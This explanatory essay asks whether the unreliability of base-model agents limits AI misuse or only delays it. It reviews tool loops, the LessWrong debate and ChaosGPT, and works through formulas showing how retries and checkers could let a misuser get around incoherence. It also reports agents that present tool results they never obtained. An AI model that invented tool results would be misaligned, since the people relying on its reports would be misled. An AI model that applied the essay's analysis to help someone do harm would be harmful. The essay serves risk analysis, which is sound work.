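# Whether the unreliability of base-model agents limits misuse or only delays it

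## What a base-model agent is, and what it would mean for unreliability to limit misuse

A base model is a large language model that developers have trained only to predict the next piece of text, not to answer questions or to follow or refuse instructions. A programmer can still turn it into an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, by connecting it to tools such as a search engine or a command line and feeding the results back in. These agents tend to be unreliable because they lose track of the task, break the format that the surrounding software expects and build on their own mistakes.

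Some people who think about AI risk treat this incoherence as a safeguard, since anyone who wanted to do harm with such a model would get little dependable work out of it. Others expect retries, better software, a little extra training or a bigger model to fix the problem easily. The dispute matters in practice because developers publish the weights of many base models, and anyone who downloads them can build whatever they like around them.

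### Predicting text and obeying instructions

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A sampling program picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Generation stops when the program picks a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit.

Predicting text well takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a page that contains the problem 347 × 28 and the start of a worked solution. To continue that page correctly, a model has to carry out the multiplication in some form. Base models learn a good deal of arithmetic, programming and factual knowledge this way, but they don't learn the habit of using it to help a user. *Training language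 models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) says that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following the user's instructions. For that work, OpenAI collected people's comparisons of rival outputs and used them to train its base model GPT-3 further. The architecture stayed the same, and the resulting models followed explicit constraints more reliably. All such training after the prediction stage is called post-training, and it turns a base model into a chat assistant.

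A base model treats an instruction as the beginning of a document. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) gave three small base models a request for a creative solution to the troubles of Clara, a student with a part-time job and a heavy course load. Llama-3.1-8B continued with another question about how Clara should decide. Gemma-3-12B wrote marking notes that promised partial credit for good ideas, and Qwen3-8B produced a line about enticing donors. The first two continuations make sense if the text is a homework sheet, which is probably where most text of that kind comes from.

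Post-training hides this tendency but doesn't remove it. Marks et al. gave Claude Opus 4.6, a fully post-trained model, the prompt "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a chat. The model continued the text as if it were part of a programmer's notebook file, and filled in the file's metadata.

In September 2022, the pseudonymous writer Janus described such models as simulators. As the blog Astral Codex Ten explains it, a language model plays out texts according to the rules of language and genre, much as physics plays out events according to physical law. The characters and processes that appear in those texts are called simulacra. A simulacrum can have aims, expertise and a temper, while the model only predicts the next token. The blog also repeats a story about a user who asked a model a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would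 answer it and got a smart one. The model was the same both times, but the second prompt called for a cleverer character.

Marks and colleagues extend this picture to commercial assistants, which they regard as one character that post-training has refined. They also point out that a developer can get a rudimentary assistant without post-training by writing the prompt as a dialogue; one earlier team put fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. A base-model agent works the same way. Its prompt begins a record of a competent worker's actions, and the model continues it. Because the worker is a simulacrum, it can be no more skilful than the model can portray, may be much less skilful, and lasts only as long as the text still looks like a record of its actions.

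### One tool loop, step by step

A tool loop is a program that repeatedly asks a model for an action, carries it out and feeds back the result. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, built an influential early one around PaLM-540B, a Google model without instruction tuning, and gave it three commands for consulting Wikipedia. "Search" returns the first five sentences of an article, or a list of similar titles if no such article exists. "Lookup" returns the next sentence that contains a given string, and "finish" hands in an answer. Suppose the question is in what year the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born. A run would go roughly like this:

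1. The program assembles a document. It opens with six other questions that people have solved by hand, each written out as a sequence of thoughts, actions and observations. The new question comes last.
2. The model continues the document. In keeping with the pattern, it writes a thought (find the architect first) and then an action, a search for the Sydney Opera House.
3. The program cuts the model off at that point, runs the search and pastes the opening of the article into the document as an observation. The opening names Jørn Utzon.
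4. The model receives the whole document again, now longer, and adds another thought and a search for Jørn Utzon.
5. The program pastes in the new result, which includes his date of birth. The model writes a finish command with the answer 1918, and the program ends the loop.

The model only extends a document here. The program runs the searches, and the worked examples guide much of what the model writes. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced the method's success in a text game of household chores mainly to how closely the examples resembled the task, and found that changes as small as swapping in synonyms could disrupt it.

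The original loop ran, with modest results. On questions that need two or more Wikipedia passages, PaLM-540B got 27.4% exactly right with the tools and 29.4% when it reasoned from memory. On a fact-checking test, the tools helped a little, with 60.9% correct against 56.3% from memory. These were short jobs, capped at seven steps for the questions and five for the fact-checking. In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) call end-to-end tests of base models infeasible for longer jobs, such as repairing software faults, because the models struggle with complex instructions and with tasks that take many turns. They instead converted recordings of successful agent runs into multiple-choice and completion questions. Their benchmark rests on this judgment of infeasibility but does not test it, so the judgment counts as informed opinion.

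### How the loops go wrong

In the worked examples, an observation always follows an action, so a base model is likely to write the observation itself, including plausible search results, before any search has run. LangChain, a software library for building agents, guards against this by default by stopping the model at the label that introduces an observation. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested thirteen post-trained agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools, in a loop that set no such stopping point. Depending on the model, the agents reported tool results without having called the tool in 0 to 42.5% of runs. Gurram attributes this largely to the loop, which accepted an action and a final answer in the same output. Invented results are also easy to mistake for success. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the models tested, scored 63.4%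 on a crude text-matching measure but 5.6% on a strict check of the same runs. Gurram tested no base models, but they have even less training that would discourage them from inventing results.

Drifting into another kind of document and failing to stop often happen together. The clearest case is in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), which involves a true base model. After further pretraining, the model improved on 15 of 16 benchmarks, but its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, dropped from 47.3 to 25.1. The score fell because the model kept writing after it had answered, not because its reasoning had become worse. On the 5,545 problems with a fixed set of possible answers, 69% of its responses began with the right one, but the strict scorer accepted only 37% of those. For example, when asked whether a drug had caused a patient's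 death, the model correctly answered "Yes" and went straight on into an invented web page about calculating expected returns.

The cause was that the training code had never rewarded the model for predicting the end-of-text token. With that token back in the training signal and everything else unchanged, the score rose to 66.4, while the share of responses that began correctly stayed at 69%. So a failure that halved a benchmark score had nothing to do with what the model could work out. It was also a bug in one training run, and other base models stop more readily. The base models that Cheng and colleagues tested ran past a limit of 4,000 tokens in at most 4.3% of attempts, although with five worked examples in the prompt they frequently went on to write further questions and answers of their own. They could also stop too soon, and frequently wrote nothing when a coding prompt ended with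 the mark that closes a block of code, presumably because the document looked complete.

*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that repeating a sentence once made another repetition more likely in over 90% of cases. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) found that repetition fell sharply in the OPT family of models up to 6.7 billion parameters, but the version with 66 billion still repeated itself heavily. According to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), it is still disputed whether the cause is repetitive training text or the trained network. In a tool loop, an agent with this problem issues the same command again and again. Yao and colleagues examined 50 of their failed runs on the Wikipedia questions and attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, a category that included runs stuck in such a loop. They suspected that the loops came from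 always choosing the most likely next token, which an operator can change with one setting.

Software outside the model can also detect when an agent is stuck in a loop. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a program that fingerprints every tool call, compares it with the 20 most recent ones and inserts a guiding message when it detects a loop. In *RADAgent* (2026), which used an open model on a genetics pipeline, a similar message ended the repetition in 12 of 14 cases, and a later check resolved the other two. The remedy is simple, but neither system is known to run on a base model, so it is unclear how well it would work on one.

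All these faults do more damage in a loop than in a single answer, because each bad output becomes part of the document that the model continues. Gurram measured this by replacing one detail in an agent's first tool call, such as the city in a weather query, with a plausible wrong one. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, this raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%.

### Misuse, misalignment and the operator

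In misuse, a person supplies the harmful goal and uses the model as a tool, as when a fraudster has it write scam letters. In misalignment, the system pursues a goal that nobody gave it. Base models raise both worries, since a simulacrum can have bad aims whether or not anybody asked for them. Incoherence affects the two differently, because a misuser can watch the run, discard what failed, correct a step by hand and start again, while a misaligned agent that loses track of what it was doing has nobody to help it recover. The misuse hazard, meaning the harm that people who want to cause it could do with a model's help, therefore depends on the model and its operator together.

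The operator's first resource is the scaffold, the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory, retries and checks. LangChain's stopping point and the nudge against repetition are both pieces of scaffold. Another is a verifier, which is anything that distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones, such as a unit test for code, a proof checker, a second model, or the operator's own review.

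Pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, measures its reliability. Pass@k, also called coverage, is the share it solves at least once in k attempts, and measures its reach. A base model in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* had a pass@1 of 7.5% and a pass@128 of 76% on a standard set of competition mathematics problems. On the 2026 edition of AIME, a harder contest, its pass@128 was zero. High coverage is of little use to an operator who cannot tell which attempts succeeded, which is why verifiers matter so much. For agents, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) adds a second variable alongside k, interaction depth, which is the number of rounds of action and feedback allowed in one attempt. At a depth of zero, the model has no tools and the measure is ordinary pass@k.

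Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full capabilities through prompting, scaffolding, larger budgets or light training. Researchers have not settled how much of post-training is elicitation and how much teaches the model something new. Marks and colleagues cite evidence on both sides: language models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but small models trained on hard chess puzzles appear to learn to solve them from scratch.

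### Limit, delay or filter

Unreliability *limits* misuse if it persists despite plausible effort by an operator to overcome it. "Plausible effort" should mean what a person with bad intentions and realistic skill, time and money would try, which is more than a single prompt but less than a leading laboratory could do. The contest problems that remained unsolved after 128 attempts may be such a limit, at least for that model and that amount of effort.

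If time, money or scale can remove a base-model agent's unreliability, then that unreliability only delays misuse. The missing end-of-text signal is a clear example, because the model already had the ability and one change to the training code made it usable. The contest problems may turn out to be another example if a larger model solves them. A delay can still help people preparing defences, provided they know roughly how long it will last.

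Unreliability *filters* misuse if it blocks some kinds and not others. Which kinds it blocks could depend on how much a failed attempt sets the user back. A fraudster can throw away nine bad letters and send the tenth, but an intruder whose first clumsy command sets off an alarm may not get a second try, in which case a high pass@k doesn't help.

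## The arguments for and against relying on incoherence

The belief that incoherence keeps base models safe comes mostly from essays and comment threads on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers argue with one another. People there seldom spell it out as a formal argument. Spelled out, it goes something like this:

1. Training a model to predict text doesn't reward it for making long plans and carrying them out.
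2. The simulacra that the model writes are short-lived and unstable, so they can't hold a long plan together either.
3. Serious harm takes a long course of coherent action.
4. Base models therefore pose little danger as agents.

The argument that incoherence limits misuse is reasonable for a model that has to do everything by itself, but much weaker when a determined person is directing it. The writers who come closest to making this argument were mostly not considering such a person.

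### Prediction and planning

Nadav Brandes (2023), in *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI*, argues that a model acquires only the abilities its training objective rewards. He compares model A, which gives satisfactory answers, with model B, which also does so but can write text that would let its future self carry out a plan no human reader would understand. The training objective doesn't favour B over A, so Brandes sees no reason to expect training to produce B.

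One objection is that people write about the plans they make. A reviewer of Thane Ruthenis's *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023) pointed out that training text contains or implies many decisions by agents, so a model might pick up some agency in learning to predict it. To guess the next entry in a programmer's debugging log, for example, it helps to know what the programmer was trying to find out. Brandes's own comparison with chess supports both sides. A model that imitates human games will end up weaker than AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned by playing to win. But the imitator still has to play whole games, and human-level planning would be enough for most people with bad intentions.

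In a toy experiment reported in *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The models learned purely by next-token prediction, writing out each step as digits, and during training they always had a correct position to start from. The researchers then let them continue from their own outputs. Larger models got closer to the target, but the error from heading for the wrong place shrank much faster with size than the error from inconsistency. The models therefore learned the goal sooner than they learned to keep up a long sequence of steps towards it. This fits the protective argument fairly well, although finding the minimum of a quadratic function is a very different task from running a phishing campaign.

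The claim that characters are short-lived follows from the simulator picture, in which a simulated character disappears once the document changes subject. A tool loop, however, tends to keep the document on one subject. Base models still drift, but how long a character lasts depends on the software as well as the model.

*Language models are not inherently safe* rejects its author's earlier view that these models might be fine as long as people took care not to generate agentic characters with them. That may be reasonable advice for a careful laboratory, but it offers no protection against someone who wants to generate such characters.

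### Who supplies the goal

Ruthenis, who is among the most sceptical in the debate about agency in language models, wrote in 2023 that scaling these models up a thousandfold with the training methods of the time wouldn't make them develop agency or end the world. He thinks the same limitation makes them both less dangerous and less useful, because a system that can't search for ways to reach a goal won't plot against anyone or invent a new field of science.

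He then explicitly excludes misuse from this argument. His remaining concerns include surveillance cheap enough to sustain a totalitarian state, and "unsavory people setting off pseudo-autonomous pseudo-agents" to cause economic or political havoc. So he does not think a lack of real agency makes a model safe in the wrong hands.

Brandes's view fits the protective argument even less well, because he didn't expect the incoherence to last. He thought people might get close to human-level breadth and robustness by chaining many calls to a model no better than GPT-4, and that nothing short of an international ban would stop them from trying. He was reassured because such systems would reason in English, so an overseer could catch a dangerous plan in the written reasoning. That doesn't protect against misuse, where the overseer is the person who asked for the plan.

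Twenty months later, Brandes (2024) restated the position in *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*. He regards pure language models as relatively safe, even when programmers chain them into complex systems, because nobody has trained them to plan ahead. He worries about open-ended reinforcement learning, meaning training that makes a model more capable by rewarding it for solving hard problems. His "pure" models include chat assistants that developers have post-trained to be helpful, so the category is considerably wider than base models.

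Another argument on the forum is that companies have had to work hard to make language models agentic, so agency is unlikely to arise by accident. That seems a fair inference about accidents, but for misuse the only relevant question is how hard it is to make a model agentic on purpose.

The premise that serious harm requires long, coherent action also looks weaker when a person is involved. A government that wants to read everybody's messages needs a model to make the same short judgment a billion times, which takes no planning. If a crime needs a long plan, the criminal can manage the plan and give the model one piece at a time. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, notes that people can misuse even a safely confined AI that only answers questions. But a human planner can't work at machine speed or direct ten thousand copies of a model at once, so incoherence may still limit misuse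 that depends on operating without people.

### Somebody will build the agent anyway

Kaj Sotala made this point about "oracles", hypothetical AIs that would only answer questions. He argued that even if somebody built a safe one, somebody else would soon build an agent, because a system that acts without waiting for a human is more effective at whatever its owner wants. Trading firms already used programs that bought and sold too fast for a human to approve each deal, and armed forces were moving towards weapons that a soldier supervises without authorising every shot. Gwern makes a similar case on economic grounds.

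One reply to Sotala is that owners want control as well as power, so the same incentives push them to build agents that obey. This may ease some of the worry about misalignment, but it doesn't limit misuse, because people who want to misuse an agent also want it to obey them.

A more serious weakness is that an incentive to build something doesn't make it buildable. Seth Herd (2023), in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, tried to show that agents were feasible too. He was writing in the first weeks of Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, two programs that used a language model to split a goal into subtasks, work on them using other software, choose what to do next and check progress. BabyAGI had taken about three days to build, with GPT-4 writing the code. Herd granted that these early versions were limited and error-prone, but expected an internet full of such bots within a year.

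Somebody had already made ChaosGPT, a copy of Auto-GPT with instructions to destroy humanity. Herd judged it too stupid to get very far, but predicted that it would get smarter with every improvement to the model and to the program around it. This is the simplest form of the argument that unreliability only delays misuse, since the malicious user and the program that runs the model in a loop already exist, and later improvements will make the agent competent.

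In a comment on *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, Herd argued that an agent requires only a smart enough model and a one-line prompt telling it to keep pursuing a goal with whatever tools it has. He wrote that people want a system that does their work, and that if legislators banned such agents, people would build them illegally or from another country. Brandes largely agreed. Elsewhere in the thread, he insisted that putting a model in a scaffold is separate from training it with open-ended reinforcement learning, and that only the training alarms him.

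That recipe depends mostly on the model being "smart enough", and in a later review of his own post Herd wrote that progress had been a bit slower than he expected. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, had worked less well by default than he had assumed. His explanation is that people don't write down their step-by-step thinking often enough for a model to learn the skill from ordinary text, so real improvements required specialised training, as in OpenAI's o1. Agents also struggled to read web pages until they could view them as images, because the code behind real pages is messy. Developers were also more enthusiastic about better models than about better agents.

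Ordinary text leaves out written reasoning that long tasks require, which supports the argument that incoherence limits misuse. But this gap looks temporary, since developers found a kind of training that narrowed it in under two years. The trouble with web pages was a nuisance, and we can learn little about agency from it. Auto-GPT normally ran on post-trained models from OpenAI, so a base model in the same loop would presumably have done worse.

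### The argument from failed elicitation

Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, treats this slow progress as evidence that the models had no latent agency to elicit. Genuine agency, he says, means staying on target across long chains of inference, even when a task becomes much more complex than the patterns the model memorised in training. He saw almost no progress on this since GPT-3.5. Software agents broke down once a codebase got complicated, and game-playing agents got stuck in loops that they escaped only by accident. Programmers were building ever more contrived scaffolds for almost no improvement. If language models had even a slight capacity for autonomy, he argued, the simplest Auto-GPT setup of early 2023 would have elicited it.

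In an exchange with another LessWrong user, he applied this to base models. People found very early that a prompt such as "let's think step by step" raises a model's scores, so models showed some ability to reason long before anyone trained them to reason at length. He knew of no comparable trick for agency, even from the circle around Janus, who popularised the simulator picture. Nobody, he said, had got better agents by telling a model to be madly obsessed with its goal. If models were ever going to learn agency from text, he would have expected it to appear in GPT-4. He still gave a 20% chance that he was wrong and that the next dumb trick would work.

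The other user drew the opposite conclusion from the history of reasoning in language models. Step-by-step prompting gets a model to write a short explanation, and making the explanation longer soon stops helping. Newer models can reason for something like 100,000 tokens, trying possibilities and learning from dead ends. This long reasoning first appeared through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, not through prompting. Only then could researchers collect about a thousand examples of it and train another model on them to reason the same way. Before those examples existed, anyone judging by failed attempts to elicit the ability would have wrongly concluded that it wasn't there.

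Agency could be in the same position now. A developer might release a model's weights when the model appears harmless, and someone might later publish a thousand examples that let the model do things that had seemed impossible for it.

This is a good reply, but it shows only that failed prompting is a poor way to rule out latent agency in base models, not that they have it. The user accepted that base models might have learned agency unusually badly, and that a skill nobody can elicit won't take control of a model's behaviour, so a base model with latent agency would do nothing with it. That makes latent agency close to irrelevant for misalignment but very relevant for misuse, because a misuser can find the thousand examples needed to elicit it.

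Somebody has to produce those examples first. According to the user, they could come from a much larger model that shows the skill without special training, or from reinforcement learning on a model that already has the skill in latent form. Either would probably be expensive for the first developer and much cheaper for everyone afterwards. If that's right, work on a completely different model could abruptly end the protection offered by an old base model.

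Ruthenis's general picture of agents has held up poorly. In February, Willison (2026) quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", and that the newer models had much better long-term coherence. But those agents run on heavily post-trained models. Their success shows that developers can get sustained work out of language models, but it does not show whether the extra training brought out an existing skill or created a new one. If it created a new one, a thousand examples may be far too few.

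### Errors that scatter and errors that repeat

Most of these writers treat incoherence as a single quality. Hägele and colleagues measured it in a way that turns out to matter a great deal to an operator. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency to go wrong in the same way every time, and variance is the inconsistency between attempts. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. A score of 0 means the model repeats its mistakes exactly, and a score of 1 means all of its error comes from variance.

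The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all post-trained, on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more their errors came from variance. Since this may only reflect that hard questions take longer, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. On the science questions and software repairs, errors were markedly more incoherent in the longer attempts than in the shorter ones, although both scored about equally well.

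Hägele and colleagues conclude that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate incoherence, and that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This does not establish a lasting safeguard against misuse, because they measure incoherence as the share of a model's errors that is random, and that share can rise even as the model becomes more reliable. Larger Qwen3 models performed better throughout and improved fastest on the hardest questions, while the random share of their remaining errors on those questions grew, in a trend that the researchers describe as noisy.

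An operator can also reduce scattered errors by asking the model again. This doesn't help if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, but if its answers vary, one of them may be right. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias did not change. They warn that this is impractical for agents acting in the world, which usually can't undo their actions and try again. So repeated attempts help a fraudster drafting letters much more than an intruder on a live network.

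### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that people can answer by experiment or by looking at the record:

- How much of a base model's failure on long tasks is random, and whether an operator can recognise a good attempt at a price worth paying. This also decides how far small errors compound over a long run.
- How much a scaffold adds to a model that stays the same. Herd expected dramatic gains, and Ruthenis reported almost none.
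- Whether larger base models stay on task for longer without any training as agents.
- Whether a small set of examples can turn a base model into a dependable agent, and how easily an ordinary misuser could get hold of the examples and run the training.
- How much serious harm people can do with short pieces of work and a human in charge of the plan, and how much requires a long run in which one visible mistake ends the attempt.

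## How retries, checkers and task length change the odds of success

People who see incoherence as a safeguard tend to multiply the success rates of the individual steps. On a long task, a model that is usually right about each step will almost never be right about all of them. People who disagree answer that the operator can try again. Both calculations are correct, but they assume different things about what happens after a mistake. A very unreliable model can finish a long task with little effort if somebody notices each mistake, can reverse it and has a fair chance of doing better next time. If any of those conditions is missing, the odds get worse, sometimes dramatically.

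### The basic formulas

Suppose a task takes n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step spoils the result. If a mistake at one step has nothing to do with mistakes at the others, the chance of getting through the whole task is p multiplied by itself n times:

chance that one run succeeds = p^n

At 99% per step, a task of 10 steps succeeds 90% of the time and a task of 100 steps 37% of the time. To find out how long a task the model can do with some chosen probability s, set p^n equal to s and solve for n:

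longest task = ln(s) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derived this formula by assuming that every step has the same independent chance of success and that the model never repairs a mistake. The AI researcher Yann LeCun had used similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, on a slide that called this kind of language model doomed. The paper drew a much more optimistic conclusion from the same mathematics. A model with a 99% chance of success per step has even odds of finishing a 69-step task, while one with a 99.9% chance has even odds of finishing a 693-step task. An improvement that would look trivial on an ordinary test therefore lets the model handle tasks ten times as long.

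Under the formula, dependable results require much shorter tasks. The model that has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps can complete only about 22 with 80% reliability, and 5 with 95%.

Retries need one more formula. If a whole attempt succeeds with probability q, it fails with probability 1−q, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1−q)^k. Therefore:

chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds = 1 − (1−q)^k

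This is pass@k for a single task, on the assumption that the attempts are independent.

### Twenty steps at 70% each

Take a harmless chore, such as filling in twenty cells of a spreadsheet where each cell depends on the one before. Say that a model gets each cell right 70% of the time. (That figure comes from no experiment and is only there to make the arithmetic easy to follow.)

One run gets all twenty cells right with probability 0.7^20, which is 0.08%, or about once in 1,250 runs. For a 95% chance of at least one fully correct run, the operator needs about 3,750 runs, or 75,000 calls to the model, and someone then has to find the correct spreadsheet among the results.

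Now suppose a perfect checker looks at each cell as soon as the model fills it in. If the cell is wrong, the software clears it and has the model try again, up to five tries in total. The model gets all five tries wrong with probability 0.3^5, or 0.24%, so each cell ends up right 99.76% of the time and the whole spreadsheet 95% of the time. Most cells need one or two tries, and the average run takes fewer than 30 calls.

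The model is as unreliable as before, but a mistake in the fifteenth cell now takes one extra call to fix, where previously it wasted the fourteen good cells before it. The table compares the two approaches for models of different quality. Its last column allows unlimited tries at each step.

| Success per step | One run of 20 steps | Full runs for a 95% chance | Average calls with a perfect check and undo at each step |
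|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 3.1 million | 40 |
| 70% | 0.08% | 3,750 | 29 |
| 90% | 12% | 24 | 22 |
| 99% | 82% | 2 | 20 |

Rerunning the whole task until it succeeds is easy with a fairly good model but hopeless with a bad one. If every step can be checked and undone, the worst model in the table needs only twice as much work as the best. For tasks like this, unreliability adds work but offers little protection against misuse.

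### A checker that lets mistakes through

Perfect checkers are rare, so let the checker accept some fraction f of the wrong steps, while still accepting all the right ones and allowing unlimited retries. Each try then ends in one of three ways. The model is right and the checker accepts the step, with probability p. The model is wrong and the checker accepts it anyway, with probability f(1−p). Otherwise the software undoes the step and asks again. Since rejected tries leave no trace, the chance that an accepted step is right is:

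p / (p + f(1−p))

If the checker passes 10% of wrong steps, each accepted step in the spreadsheet is right with probability 0.7/0.73, or about 96%. The chance that twenty accepted steps are all right is then only 43%, and it falls to 9% if the checker passes 30% of wrong steps.

When a checker can miss errors, more tries don't solve the problem, because each one is another chance for a wrong step to pass. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) pointed out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that this limits accuracy whatever the budget. They tested it on short programming problems, using ordinary unit tests as the checker and a much larger hidden set of tests to determine which programs were actually correct. When they penalized wrong programs that passed the checker, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. For some weak models and high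 penalties, the best number was zero.

A checker can also reject good work. If it never passes a wrong step, this only adds time. But if it passes 10% of wrong steps, also rejecting half of the right ones cuts success on the spreadsheet from 43% to 19%, because the model has to make more tries and more of its mistakes get past. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the general formula for the ceiling on success, which is a/s, where a is the share of tries that are both right and accepted and s is the share that the checker accepts. The paper also reports that a coding agent fixed 32.5% of a set of software faults in a single run each, but only 25.1% after a language model screened the fixes, because the screen rejected correct ones and the agent had no second attempt.

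Real checkers vary widely in how many wrong answers they accept. On the programming problems, Iyengar found that the standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early and fairly weak chat model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stronger models seem to make more convincing mistakes. Even so, Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted programs were wrong more often when they came from weaker models, which can happen because so few of those models' programs are right to begin with.

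Language models do worse as judges. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a judge picked at random from a group of eight accepted 93% of the right answers, but also 51% of the wrong ones. If the checker in the spreadsheet example were that lenient, the chance of success would be about 1.5%. Adding judges wouldn't solve this, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. On hard science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and taking the majority vote of nine calls raised the average ceiling from 57% to 64%.

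An operator with a mediocre step checker can instead check the finished product and start again if it's wrong. With a 43% chance of success per run, five runs give a 94% chance of at least one good spreadsheet, for about 140 calls. Even at 9% per run, 33 runs and some 840 calls give a similar chance. So a step checker that lets mistakes through is a serious obstacle mainly when nobody can recognise the right final result, or when the operator gets only one run.

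### Tasks with no undo

All of this assumes that a failed step has no lasting effects. That's easy to arrange in a spreadsheet, but elsewhere a wrong action may delete a file, send a message or alert somebody.

*Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to back out of unproductive attempts, points out that revising a decision in the text doesn't reverse what the action did to the environment. Restarting the whole task resets the environment but discards the good steps. The paper's method returns to an earlier state and keeps the steps before it, along with notes on what went wrong. An earlier system, GA-Rollback, returns to an earlier state by resetting the environment and replaying the actions up to that point. Both methods need an environment that software can reset, which agents acting in the world usually lack.

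To see how much this matters, give the agent a perfect checker and unlimited retries again, but let some fraction d of its failed actions end the run for good, through detection or damage. The mathematics is the same as for the careless checker, with d in place of f:

chance of getting through one step = p / (p + d(1−p))

If 5% of failed actions end the run, the twenty-step task succeeds 65% of the time, and if 20% do, it succeeds 19% of the time. A model that is right 70% of the time makes between eight and nine mistakes, on average, before it completes twenty correct steps, so even a small chance that each mistake ends the run becomes a large one over the whole task.

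The formulas match, but retrying may not always be possible. An operator who discovers a spoiled spreadsheet can run the job again. Someone whose failed action got them caught, or destroyed the thing they were after, may never get another try, which would leave their chance of success at 19%. We would need records of actual misuse to judge how much a failure sets someone back in practice.

A better model helps because it makes fewer mistakes. If 20% of failures are still fatal, raising the model's accuracy per step from 70% to 90% raises the chance of completing all twenty steps from 19% to 64%. At 99% accuracy, the chance is 96%. By contrast, accuracy hardly mattered for the spreadsheet, which had a perfect check and undo. On tasks without an undo, unreliability obstructs an operator, but only as long as the available models remain that unreliable.

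### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The formulas treat p as a fixed number. To test this assumption, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. The models could look up numbers and add them almost perfectly as separate tasks, but they made mistakes when they had to do both while keeping a running total, and their accuracy fell as the task went on.

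To test whether the length of the conversation alone explained this, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. With every past answer corrected, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, so length explained some of the decline. But the more wrong answers they put in the history, the worse the models did on the next question, an effect they call self-conditioning. Much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfectly accurate after 100 turns of correct history, but still made more mistakes after reading their own mistakes.

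The proposed explanation is that a model trained to predict text will continue whatever kind of record it is given, including a record of bad arithmetic. The models in these experiments were post-trained, but the explanation applies at least as well to a base model, which is trained only to predict text. The effect also resembles base models' tendency to repeat themselves, and Gurram's finding that one planted error in a tool call makes later answers worse.

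Training that base models have not had can remove the effect. When the Qwen3 models used their thinking mode, which comes from reinforcement learning and makes them reason at length before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Thinking also let models do far more in a single answer. DeepSeek-V3 failed at as few as four additions when it had to answer directly, while R1, its thinking version, managed more than 100.

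A much simpler fix is to hide the old mistakes. Gemma3-12B kept going for longer when the software showed it only the last few turns. This works for a running total because the latest total contains everything that matters, but it wouldn't suit a task that depends on information from fifty turns ago. In the spreadsheet example, software that undoes a bad cell can also delete the failed attempt from the prompt, so the model doesn't see it again.

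*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested the same range of Qwen3 models with a counter that they had to write down and read back at every step. Inserting extra blocks of text into the prompt disrupted the counter far more than the work within each step.

An adding task is very different from a real agent's job. To gauge how common the problem is, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of the failures on a test of general assistants, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a test of household chores. These estimates are rough because whether a step was wrong is often a matter of opinion.

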